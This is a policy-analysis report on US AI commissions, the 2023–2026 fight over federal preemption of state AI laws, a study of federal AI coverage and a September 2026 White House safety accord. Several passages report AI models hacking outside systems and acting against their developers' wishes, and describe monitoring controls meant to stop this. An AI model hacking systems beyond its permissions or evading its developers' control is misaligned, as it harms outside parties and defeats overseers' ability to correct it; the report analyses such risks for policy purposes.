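The commission treated cyberattacks as by far the most urgent risk on its list. During the commission's eight months of work, Anthropic released Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software flaws. This ability led the co-chairs to write that such models were "fundamentally changing the global security landscape". The commission warned that if adversaries deployed comparable abilities first, the result "could prove catastrophic for US national security and economic stability".

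It argues that a model good at finding software flaws helps whichever side has it first. If American companies stay ahead, hospitals, banks and power companies have some months to patch their systems before a hostile state can attack them with an equally capable model. It therefore treats keeping the lead as a safety measure that is "buying time" for defenders.

The argument works only if the lead is long enough and the defenders use it. The commission reported that the gap between American and Chinese models continues to narrow, which casts doubt on the first condition. It took the second more seriously. It asked Congress to fund the national database of known software flaws and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and to replace the board that investigated major cyber incidents until the government dissolved it. It also wanted a centre where companies and agencies could share warnings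 about attacks on AI systems.

This framing also leaves out criminal gangs that misuse American models, because its catastrophic scenario requires an adversary to get there first. The commission wanted American companies to publish more models that anyone can download and modify, partly because Chinese ones had become so popular. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. The commission asked for ways to assess that risk, but did not say what should happen if an assessment found it was high.

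### The governance chapter

Coley Felt and Ryan Pan of the Council wrote the governance chapter, which treats the federal government largely as a customer. By April 2026, agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. The rules for these uses come mainly from memoranda by the White House budget office, and agencies apply them unevenly. No statute sets consistent national standards or defines which uses are permissible.

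The commission mainly recommends a "coherent federal regulatory framework" of mandatory and voluntary standards on risk tiering, procurement, data governance, transparency and incident reporting. Risk tiering is the graded approach that the Chamber commission also recommended. Transparency requirements make companies disclose how a system works or what it was trained on. Under incident reporting, developers or users of AI tell an authority when a system fails or causes harm, much as airlines do, so that others can avoid the same failure.

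These headings are more demanding than a lobby for light regulation would choose, and the commission wanted the framework partly to reduce reliance on industry-led standards. But the chapter doesn't specify the number of tiers, which standards would be compulsory, what counts as an incident or who would receive the reports. The Chamber commission had at least proposed three tiers and a compulsory impact assessment. The Atlantic Council commission described its recommendations as "directional rather than prescriptive", which makes it easier for twenty-one people to accept them, but a legislator would find them harder to use.

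The chapter also discusses preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. Felt and Pan considered the differing state laws a burden on compliance and innovation. They also warned that "poorly designed federal preemption" could override state rules on civil rights and public safety, which they called legitimate concerns for many Americans. This warning appears in the chapter's account of current tensions but not in the recommendations. These call for a federal framework that would reduce reliance on "diverging" state rules, but they do not specify whether states could keep stronger protections. A federal minimum that states may exceed would address the warning, whereas a federal maximum would override stronger state protections, as Felt and Pan feared.

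Most of the chapter's other domestic advice is about buying AI. The commission wanted the government to be a "catalytic adopter", with faster procurement, contracts based on outcomes and better-trained officials. Three commissioners worked in their companies' public-sector businesses and stood to gain from faster purchasing, though the advice may still be good. According to the talent chapter, trained officials are also a safeguard, because a contracting officer who understands AI can hold a vendor to account.

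### The national AI scorecard

The commission's most distinctive proposal is a national scorecard to track American competitiveness in AI. The commission argued that existing figures are scattered across agencies and universities, and that policymakers rely too much on models' test scores rather than their performance in actual use. It also wanted to separate early warnings, such as a shortage of trained teachers, from later results, such as productivity gains or a public backlash.

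The scorecard has seven groups of indicators, one for public trust and one for each of the commission's six areas of work. The commission explains what each group is for:

- Public trust covers confidence in AI systems and in the institutions that use them.
- Innovation covers funding and the economic value that results from it.
- Talent covers the supply of skilled people, including foreign specialists and federal staff.
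- Governance covers how quickly and competently agencies adopt and oversee AI.
- Supply chain covers computing capacity, hardware, software and networks.
- Energy covers power capacity, where it is and how fast it grows.
- Allies covers shared research, technical standards and cooperation on AI safety.

The commission comes closest to addressing harm in the energy group, where it wanted new capacity spread out to limit the strain on any one region, and in the allies group, through cooperation on safety. In its seven explanations, it does not mention counting the people whom AI has injured, defrauded, wrongly rejected or put out of work. An individual indicator in the accompanying tables may still relate to one of these harms, but the commission did not make harm the focus of any group.

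The trust group is a poor substitute for measures of harm because it tracks public opinion. People can distrust a system that works well or trust one that marks down their job applications without their knowledge. The commission knew that direct measures existed, because it listed metrics that track AI incidents among the scattered data it wanted to bring together. It had also just recommended incident reporting, which would produce the figures such a scorecard needs.

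The commission's best measure of harm is in the talent chapter, separate from the scorecard. It asked the Department of Labor to publish a quarterly assessment of the jobs lost and created because of AI in each sector, modelled on the monthly jobs report, with attention to wages and entry-level work.

### How the report treats the nine risks

| Risk | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Mentioned | Civil rights rules that preemption could override; a reference to security uses that might weaken them |
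| Privacy and surveillance | Recommended on | Investment in privacy-enhancing technology; surveillance appears as a practice of authoritarian states |
| Jobs and working conditions | Recommended on | A quarterly count of lost and new jobs; retraining |
| Concentration of power | Discussed | Reliance on a few chipmakers; a few companies and countries holding most talent and capital |
| Environmental harm | Recommended on | Water recycling at data centres |
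| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Recommended on | Stronger federal cybersecurity bodies and shared threat warnings |
| Military accident and escalation | Discussed | Miscalculation, harm to civilians and machines that act faster than governments can consult |
| Loss of control | Mentioned | Agents that "risk undermining human control" |
| Falling behind a rival country | Recommended on | The subject of the whole report |

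Discrimination is the most surprising of these omissions. The Chamber's commission received the top grade for covering it. The Atlantic Council's commission had more members and made more recommendations, but it described no biased hiring tool, loan model or police system. It referred to "unbiased" AI only when describing federal purchasing rules and American models that do not censor.

The commission received top grades on environment and misuse, but it addressed only a narrow part of each risk. It did not discuss greenhouse gas emissions, and it mentioned climate change only as an insurance risk that pushes up electricity prices. It objected to coal because the public dislikes it and the plants are old. All its detailed proposals on misuse concern cybersecurity, and it mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in only one sentence, about work that companies were already doing.

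The commissioners missed several chances to consider concentration of power among AI companies. They wrote that military use of AI gives industry "unprecedented leverage" over security, but asked only what companies should do to support national priorities. In the energy chapter, they imagined a single AI model dominating the world market, but considered only its uncertain effect on electricity demand. To narrow the gap between companies and universities, they proposed more public computing power for researchers, much as the Chamber commission wanted to widen access to data.

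The military grade could be one step higher, because the commission recommended that allies share arrangements for testing defence AI. But the stated purpose was readiness and competitiveness, and the commission's discussion of accidents, in the last chapter, is a list of questions for a later body to answer.

On loss of control, a section titled "Risks of frontier models and AGI" names organisations that test models and work on public safety, but does not describe what an AGI might do wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The commission recommends funding to evaluate AI and assure its performance, and a wider international role for a federal programme on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Both measures could help people keep control of AI, but the commission presented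 the funding as a way to keep innovation going and the wider role as a way to promote security, compatibility and adoption.

### What members said elsewhere

Some members and their organisations spoke more bluntly outside the commission. On April 30, 2026, a month before the commission's report, Kempe published a column calling Mythos, "not the Iran war", the most significant geopolitical warning of the time. In June, *The Governance Layer* (2026), a primer from the Paladin Global Institute, which Walden leads, criticised industry for racing to deploy AI "without the understanding needed to ensure safety, security, accountability, and trust". The commission, which Walden co-chaired, made no comparable accusation against the companies.

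Five of the commissioners' employers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the risk of AI helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Forum is the body behind the commission's one sentence on such weapons. These companies had therefore already accepted this catastrophic risk as a proper subject for company policy, but the commission made no recommendation specific to it.

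The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The commission gave the dispute one sentence, as an example of tension between procurement, safety policies and national security, and did not say what Anthropic had objected to. Anthropic's head of external affairs sat on the commission and the Pentagon was among the Council's largest donors, so the staff had an obvious reason to be tactful. Whether they left out the objection for that reason is a guess, because the Council did not publish its drafts.

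These comparisons show that several of the companies were already discussing catastrophic risk in public, which weakens the idea that they joined the commission to keep it out of the report. A commission that needs agreement from a chipmaker, a cloud provider, a consultancy and several rival AI developers may end up with only what all of them can accept.

### The case for the report

The Atlantic Council said from the first day that the commission's mandate was American leadership. The launch event on June 1 was titled *How the US and allies can win the AI era* (Atlantic Council, 2026). The commission was not asked to survey AI's harms, and accounts of harms such as biased lending software are available elsewhere.

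The report also does not always favour its members. It recommends charging data-centre companies for the grid they need and making some standards mandatory. Industry filled two-thirds of the commission's seats, but its members wanted different things. On chip exports, the energy chapter argues that selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices for American data centres. That argument suits Amazon, Google and Microsoft better than Nvidia or AMD. The supply-chain chapter recommends controls that do not hurt American companies' commercial prospects, which suits the chipmakers.

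The competitiveness frame also has a practical defence. Senators who would ignore a report on algorithmic harm may fund safety testing if they believe a bad accident would help China. The commission itself argued that serious safety or security failures "risk setting the industry back by years". That reasoning brings safety research, incident reporting and cybersecurity within the mandate without giving up the goal of winning.

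By the same reasoning, a hiring tool that screens out disabled applicants may never slow the American AI industry, so a commission on leadership could leave it to others. The mandate does not justify omitting AI systems that their developers could not correct or shut down. Such a system would be the kind of failure the commission said could set the industry back by years, and the country with the most advanced models would probably face it first.

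## The push for a single federal rule, 2023 to 2026

The two business commissions focused on different harms, but both objected to differing state laws. The Chamber's commissioners warned of an "uneven patchwork", and the Atlantic Council's wanted the country to rely less on "diverging" state rules. A patchwork is an unusual AI risk because it consists of the laws that states pass against harms that AI systems cause or help people cause, such as bias and cyberattacks. The risk falls on the companies that have to comply and, if compliance slows the technology down, on the people who would have benefited from it sooner.

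Between 2023 and 2026 the complaint spread from the Chamber's documents to a budget bill, a presidential order and several draft bills in Congress. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

### The patchwork in the Chamber's documents

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's commission had used the patchwork of state laws as an argument for federal regulation. By the end of 2023, the Chamber had shifted its focus to the state laws themselves. It joined more than 60 state and local chambers in an open letter asking state leaders to put AI development first and oppose a patchwork of rules. In its summary, the Chamber warned that state proposals could "stifle innovation, especially for small businesses" and gave one example, a set of rules that California was considering under its privacy act.

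The Chamber still wanted a law. It asked for a "risk-based federal framework" that would give companies enough certainty to invest, and it offered its commission's report as the model for it. It left states the job of promoting AI in schools, businesses and their own agencies.

In the same weeks, the Chamber also called for a national law on personal data to prevent a "disjointed state-by-state approach". American business groups have long made this argument about many kinds of regulation, so the word "patchwork" in an official text is weak evidence that the officials got it from the Chamber.

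### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget bill. It would bar states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote.

Automated decision systems include software that ranks job applicants, so the moratorium would have stopped Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination and New York City's rule that employers must have hiring software audited for bias. It would also have blocked the frontier-model law that California passed that September. It exempted criminal penalties, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. States could still have prosecuted people under criminal laws against deepfake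 pornography, but they could not have enforced a civil duty on chatbot companies to protect children.

The committee's text included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Chamber, by contrast, had asked states in 2023 to hold back because Congress would write something better.

In March 2025, OpenAI answered a public White House request for ideas on AI policy by proposing a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, together with relief from "overly burdensome state laws". That submission is better evidence of influence than a shared phrase, because the company made a specific written request two months before the House acted. It still doesn't show that committee staff worked from it. The industry was also divided. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the *New York Times* in June that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" and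 asked for a federal transparency standard.

The Senate's budget rules made a plain ban on state AI laws hard to pass, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general had already objected to the House version, and in late June seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the pause to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and people's names and likenesses. The exemptions applied only if a law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would have given companies grounds to challenge any exempted law in court. Blackburn withdrew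 her support a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate approved her motion 99 to 1 on July 1.

The four honorary co-chairs whom the Atlantic Council commission appointed that autumn had already voted on the moratorium or on a bill containing it. Senators Todd Young and John Hickenlooper were among the 99 who voted to remove it. In the House, Jay Obernolte sat on the committee that wrote the moratorium and voted for the bill that contained it, while Suzan DelBene voted against the bill. Their later views on preemption therefore did not come from the commission.

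### The Action Plan and the executive order

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Since Congress would not bar state laws, the administration turned to funding and existing agencies. The plan directed federal agencies with AI funding to consider each state's "regulatory climate" and limit awards where state rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its powers. The plan also told agencies to leave alone "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but did not define "prudent".

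The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It also asked for research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and on keeping AI systems under control. The administration was willing to fund the research on control despite its hostility to regulation. The plan also covered biosecurity and the testing of frontier models for national security risks.

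House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, this one worked through federal agencies. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list onerous state laws, and agencies to withhold some broadband funds from states with listed laws. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state rule requiring changes to a model's truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

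The order used Colorado's law as its example of bad state regulation. It argued that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might itself cause bias by forcing models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Two months before the order, Colorado's governor had set up the working group that rewrote the law, so the order cannot have started the rewrite, though it may have helped the group's proposal through the legislature.

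The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI.

| Official step | What business had written | What officials wrote |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | The Chamber, 2023: the federal government "should take the lead" | No state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI |
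| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | OpenAI, March 2025: "overly burdensome state laws" | Funding limits for states with "burdensome AI regulations" |
| Executive order, December 2025 | The Chamber, 2023: harm "especially for small businesses" | "A patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", hard "particularly for start-ups" |
| House draft, June 2026 | The Chamber, 2023: a "risk-based federal framework" | Obernolte: "a clear federal framework that promotes innovation" |

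The middle two rows are worded similarly, but the evidence behind them differs. OpenAI sent its text to the White House in response to a request for material for the plan, so the route from that text to the plan is documented. For the Chamber, the record shows a public campaign: Crenshaw's testimony, the commission's report in a Senate hearing record and the letter to the states. The Chamber and the Trump administration also differed over President Biden's executive order on AI, which is evidence against a simple line of influence from one to the other. In November 2023 the Chamber welcomed parts of the order and said that several of its priorities matched those of the Chamber's commission, while the Action Plan said that the order foreshadowed an "onerous regulatory regime".

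Industry also had a more direct way to influence federal policy than through a commission. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the president's adviser on AI, and the December order made him one of two officials responsible for drafting the bill.

### One rule or fifty

The case for uniformity is strongest for rules on how companies build models. A company trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere, so it cannot easily meet one state's safety standard and ignore another's. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon also takes classified knowledge that federal agencies have and state agencies lack. And a large state can in practice set the rule for the whole country, which gives its legislators power over people in other states who cannot vote for them.

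The Chamber's argument about small businesses, if good evidence supports it, would justify displacing state consumer and employment rules. Few small businesses train frontier models. They are much more likely to buy a hiring tool or a customer-service chatbot, so the state laws that affect them are those on notices, record-keeping and appeals. The technical argument would justify displacing the frontier rules instead, but advocates of preemption often use both arguments at once.

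One argument for state action is that Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law in the three years after the Chamber's commission asked for one, while states did pass AI laws. A state can also correct a mistake fairly quickly, as Colorado did two years after its first act, and states that act early give Congress results to study. The attorneys general who opposed the moratorium had a practical concern, because they handle residents' complaints and would have lost the means to act on them.

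Much of this disagreement depends on what the federal law would contain. A federal minimum would address most of the concern about unprotected residents but little of the concern about differing state rules, and a federal maximum would do the reverse. A moratorium on state rules with no federal rules to replace them, which lost by 98 votes, would give companies uniformity but leave residents unprotected.

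### The drafts of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of the year's main drafts, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft would displace state laws on AI development for three years and extend a 2015 law on sharing warnings about cyberattacks until 2035. In return for the pause on state laws, the largest developers would accept audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists these developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

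This freeze is shorter than the moratorium, offers federal rules in exchange, and stays closer to the subject where the case for uniform rules is strongest. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a draft aimed mainly at frontier developers that leaves most businesses using AI outside its direct scope. On that reading, a state could still require an employer to explain an automated rejection, but could not make a developer publish a safety plan. That boundary is hard to draw, because some state consumer laws put duties on the developer, such as telling buyers about a tool's known limits. Tech Times took the freeze to cover consumer protections, and unions and consumer groups opposed it.

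House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although a Democrat had co-written it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had a different objection, that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The Atlantic Council commission had published its report on June 1, with Obernolte as an honorary co-chair, but the dates make it unlikely that the commission shaped the bill. The draft's file is time-stamped June 2, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages after bipartisan negotiations, too long to have been written in a day. Commission members may have talked to Obernolte during their eight months of work, but he had his own sources. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* records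 that in 2024 he chaired a House task force on AI that produced 66 findings on 15 subjects. He could just as well have influenced the commission.

In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms that Reuters had obtained. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

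One of Reuters' four sources was a lobbyist involved in the talks, so at least one lobbyist had access while the text could still change. Comparing wording could not establish this. The sourcing does not show whom the lobbyist represented or whether anything changed as a result.

Colorado's first act had also imposed a duty of care, to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Senate negotiators wanted to apply a duty of care to catastrophic risk, while overriding the kind of state law that applied it to discrimination. Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, was one of the negotiators and wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear threats.

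| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What it would spare | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all rules aimed at AI, for ten years | Criminal penalties; general laws | Dead; the Senate struck it |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Most of the same rules, for five years | Child safety, abuse material, names and likenesses, if the burden on AI was not "undue" | Dead; Blackburn withdrew |
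| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers onerous, by lawsuits and funding conditions | In the bill it asked for: child safety, data-centre infrastructure, states' own use of AI | Binds federal agencies only; the bill has not passed |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Most laws on how businesses use AI | Released for comment; not law |
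| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws | Not settled in public | No agreed law |

Child safety has kept more protection than any other subject. Blackburn made it a condition of the compromise, and Trump's order exempted it. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to work on child safety bills. No proposal in the table gave rules against discrimination the same protection.

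### What federal documents already cover

Preemption does less damage to residents if federal policy already deals with the harms that state laws address. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) provides a way to check whether it does. The study covers 684 federal documents from AGORA, including bills, statutes, executive orders and agency papers, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document against the 24 risk categories of the MIT repository. A document scored 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it gave the risk no more than a few sentences, and 3 if it set out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

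The researchers reported two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention it, and depth is the share of those mentions that scored 3. The table gives both for the risks on this report's checklist that have a close equivalent in the study.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | 112 | 16% | 43% |
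| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Jobs and working conditions | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 5% |

Federal documents most often mention security flaws in AI systems (332 documents), gaps in governance (267) and unreliable systems (261). Competitive dynamics, the races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems, come next (251), with a depth of only 16%. Only one document in the set gave specific measures on concentration of power, and only two did on environmental harm. The Chamber's commission proposed no measures on either subject, which was typical of federal documents.

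Loss of control has the same breadth as environmental harm but much more depth. Ten documents set out measures on it, which is few for a risk that Senate leaders were trying to legislate on by the autumn, although the study's cut-off came months before their talks.

Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the judgement of 272 experts, who had rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors was to each risk. The ratings came from a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The researchers converted each 1-to-5 rating into a number between 0 and 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Finance, for example, had the top rating for fraud, which converts to 1, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. To get one score for a sector,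 they squared its 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives the largest gaps extra weight. On a second version of the score, which also counts how detailed the coverage is, finance and health care had the widest gaps. Public administration and national security had far more detailed coverage, with specific measures in over two-thirds of the documents that mention them.

The scores rank sectors but do not measure how much regulation is missing. Almost every pair has a positive gap because no sector could appear in every document. AGORA also leaves out general laws, many of which apply to finance and health care. The Civil Rights Act, for example, covers a biased hiring tool without mentioning AI. A bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute. The team behind the classifications compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents before using one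 to classify the rest.

With those limits, the study gives moderate support to the states. If Congress displaced state AI laws now, general law would still apply, but few federal documents written for AI contain measures on jobs or market power that could replace a state's. Hung and colleagues suggest that state and local governments may have to step in where federal coverage is thin.

### The White House accord

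While the bills were pending, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page pact at the White House on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the pact followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Basu also reported that the president called it "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

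Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company accepted:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
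- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of all of them.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when officials from the president's AI task force met the six companies. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board review is weaker than the others. In the statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the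 January date to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards for those audits are due, and they will write the standards themselves. In 2023 the Chamber's commission declined to recommend compulsory audits because nobody had set standards for auditors, and the accord does not resolve that objection.

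It also covers biological and chemical weapons and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, risks that the Atlantic Council's commission barely discussed. Four of the six signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic) had an executive on that commission, and four months after its report they promised to watch for both. The summer's incidents probably explain most of the change, since the companies had the same interests in September as in June.

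So some safety measures did return as voluntary commitments while statutes stalled. The accord covers misuse and models that escape their limits. Its four layers contain nothing on discrimination, privacy, jobs, market power or the environment, which are the subjects of most of the state laws that preemption would displace. The arrangement also resembles the exchange OpenAI proposed in March 2025, in which companies would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws. So far the companies have made the promises, but Congress has not granted the relief.

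Attendees at the White House disagreed about the accord's purpose. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's text refers to future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out a statute.

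Treating promises as a first step has a precedent. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and in September from eight more. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them an "important bridge to government action". That action came in October as an executive order, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025 and no statute followed.

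Congress may have more success with a federal rule this time. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September than before, although progress looked likely to be slow. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Smith and two co-authors (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the differing state laws to remain after Democrats take control, but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again, and the companies' standards are due at the end of that month.

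## The National Security Commission on AI and later security reports

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year to set military policy, and the commission's recommendations that became law did so mainly through later acts. The commission published its final report on March 1, 2021, ten months before the US Chamber of Commerce launched its own AI commission.

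### Mandate and members

According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, Congress wanted advice on how AI could "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs" of the country. Most subjects on its list concerned national strength, such as competitiveness, technological advantage, research money and skilled workers, but it also included the risks of military use, ethical concerns and the future evolution of AI. These terms covered accidental war and the question of how powerful AI might become, but not a private employer's biased hiring software.

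Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair.

Four of the people named in NSCAI's *Executive Summary* held senior jobs at large technology companies at the time. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies for the intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie had been its first chief executive. The others came mainly from research institutes, universities and past government posts. None of the people named represented a trade union or a civil rights group.

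The big companies therefore had a much smaller share of the seats than on the Atlantic Council's commission, but they had a direct interest in the outcome. All four sold cloud computing, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle spent much of the security commission's life fighting over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Advice that the government should adopt AI faster was good for their business, regardless of its merits.

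### The lawsuit over open meetings

The commission worked almost entirely in private for its first year. The privacy group EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's records in February 2019 and sued that September. According to the complaint quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. Nat'l Sec. Comm'n on Artificial Intelligence*, the commissioners had by then held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing an agenda or minutes.

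The case concerned two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release existing documents on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. In December 2019 the judge ruled that the commission was an agency under the first law. In June 2020, in *EPIC v. AI Commission*, the judge ruled that one body could fall under both laws. Lawfare, a legal site, explained that the commission now had to hold open meetings as well as answer requests for its records.

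EPIC and the government settled in July 2021, four months after the final report. EPIC (2021) credited the two rulings with forcing the commission to operate openly. In their preface, the commissioners wrote that they had been "committed to transparency" and listed five public plenary sessions, more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment and over 2,500 pages released under information requests, but did not mention the lawsuit.

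The June ruling came too late to affect the commission's early advice. The commission had already sent Congress an interim report in November 2019 and a first set of quarterly recommendations in March 2020, and committees were drafting the next defence act. But the public saw a full draft of the final report in January 2021, so outsiders can compare the draft with the final version, which they cannot do for the Atlantic Council's report.

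### Falling behind as the main risk

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work opened the report with what they called an uncomfortable message, that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. Russia receives less attention and appears mostly as a reckless military power that tested robot vehicles on the battlefield in Syria. The trade publication Inside Defense observed that the commission approached most of its findings "through the lens of competition with China".

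If falling behind is the main danger, delay is dangerous too. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) argued that slow adoption would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans", who might have to fight a modern enemy with old equipment. By this reasoning, an official who holds back a new system for another year of tests is taking a risk on someone else's behalf. The commissioners also cautioned against haste, quoting a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that a badly designed weapon could escalate a conflict.

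Most of their remedies were large public investments. Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and about $35 billion to rebuild American chip manufacturing. They pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, a new academy to train digital specialists for government, and an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025.

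The evidence for an AI race with China is less solid than the draft's tone suggests. Its claim that China was already a peer in some areas rests on a footnote to a 2020 article that Schmidt co-wrote, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* The Chamber of Commerce's commission similarly relied on one of its own members. China did have a national AI plan with dates and funding, so the commissioners had reason to worry. Their case for spending was stronger when it relied on the dependence on one chip plant, which anyone could check, than when it relied on a ranking of national AI ability.

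The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected that the report strengthened a belief, already common among senior officials of both parties, that the United States was in a long struggle with China for global supremacy. The commissioners left some room for cooperation. They thought cutting off all technical ties with China would hurt American research, and they were happy to race alongside other countries to find vaccines.

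### Attacks, unreliable systems and civil liberties

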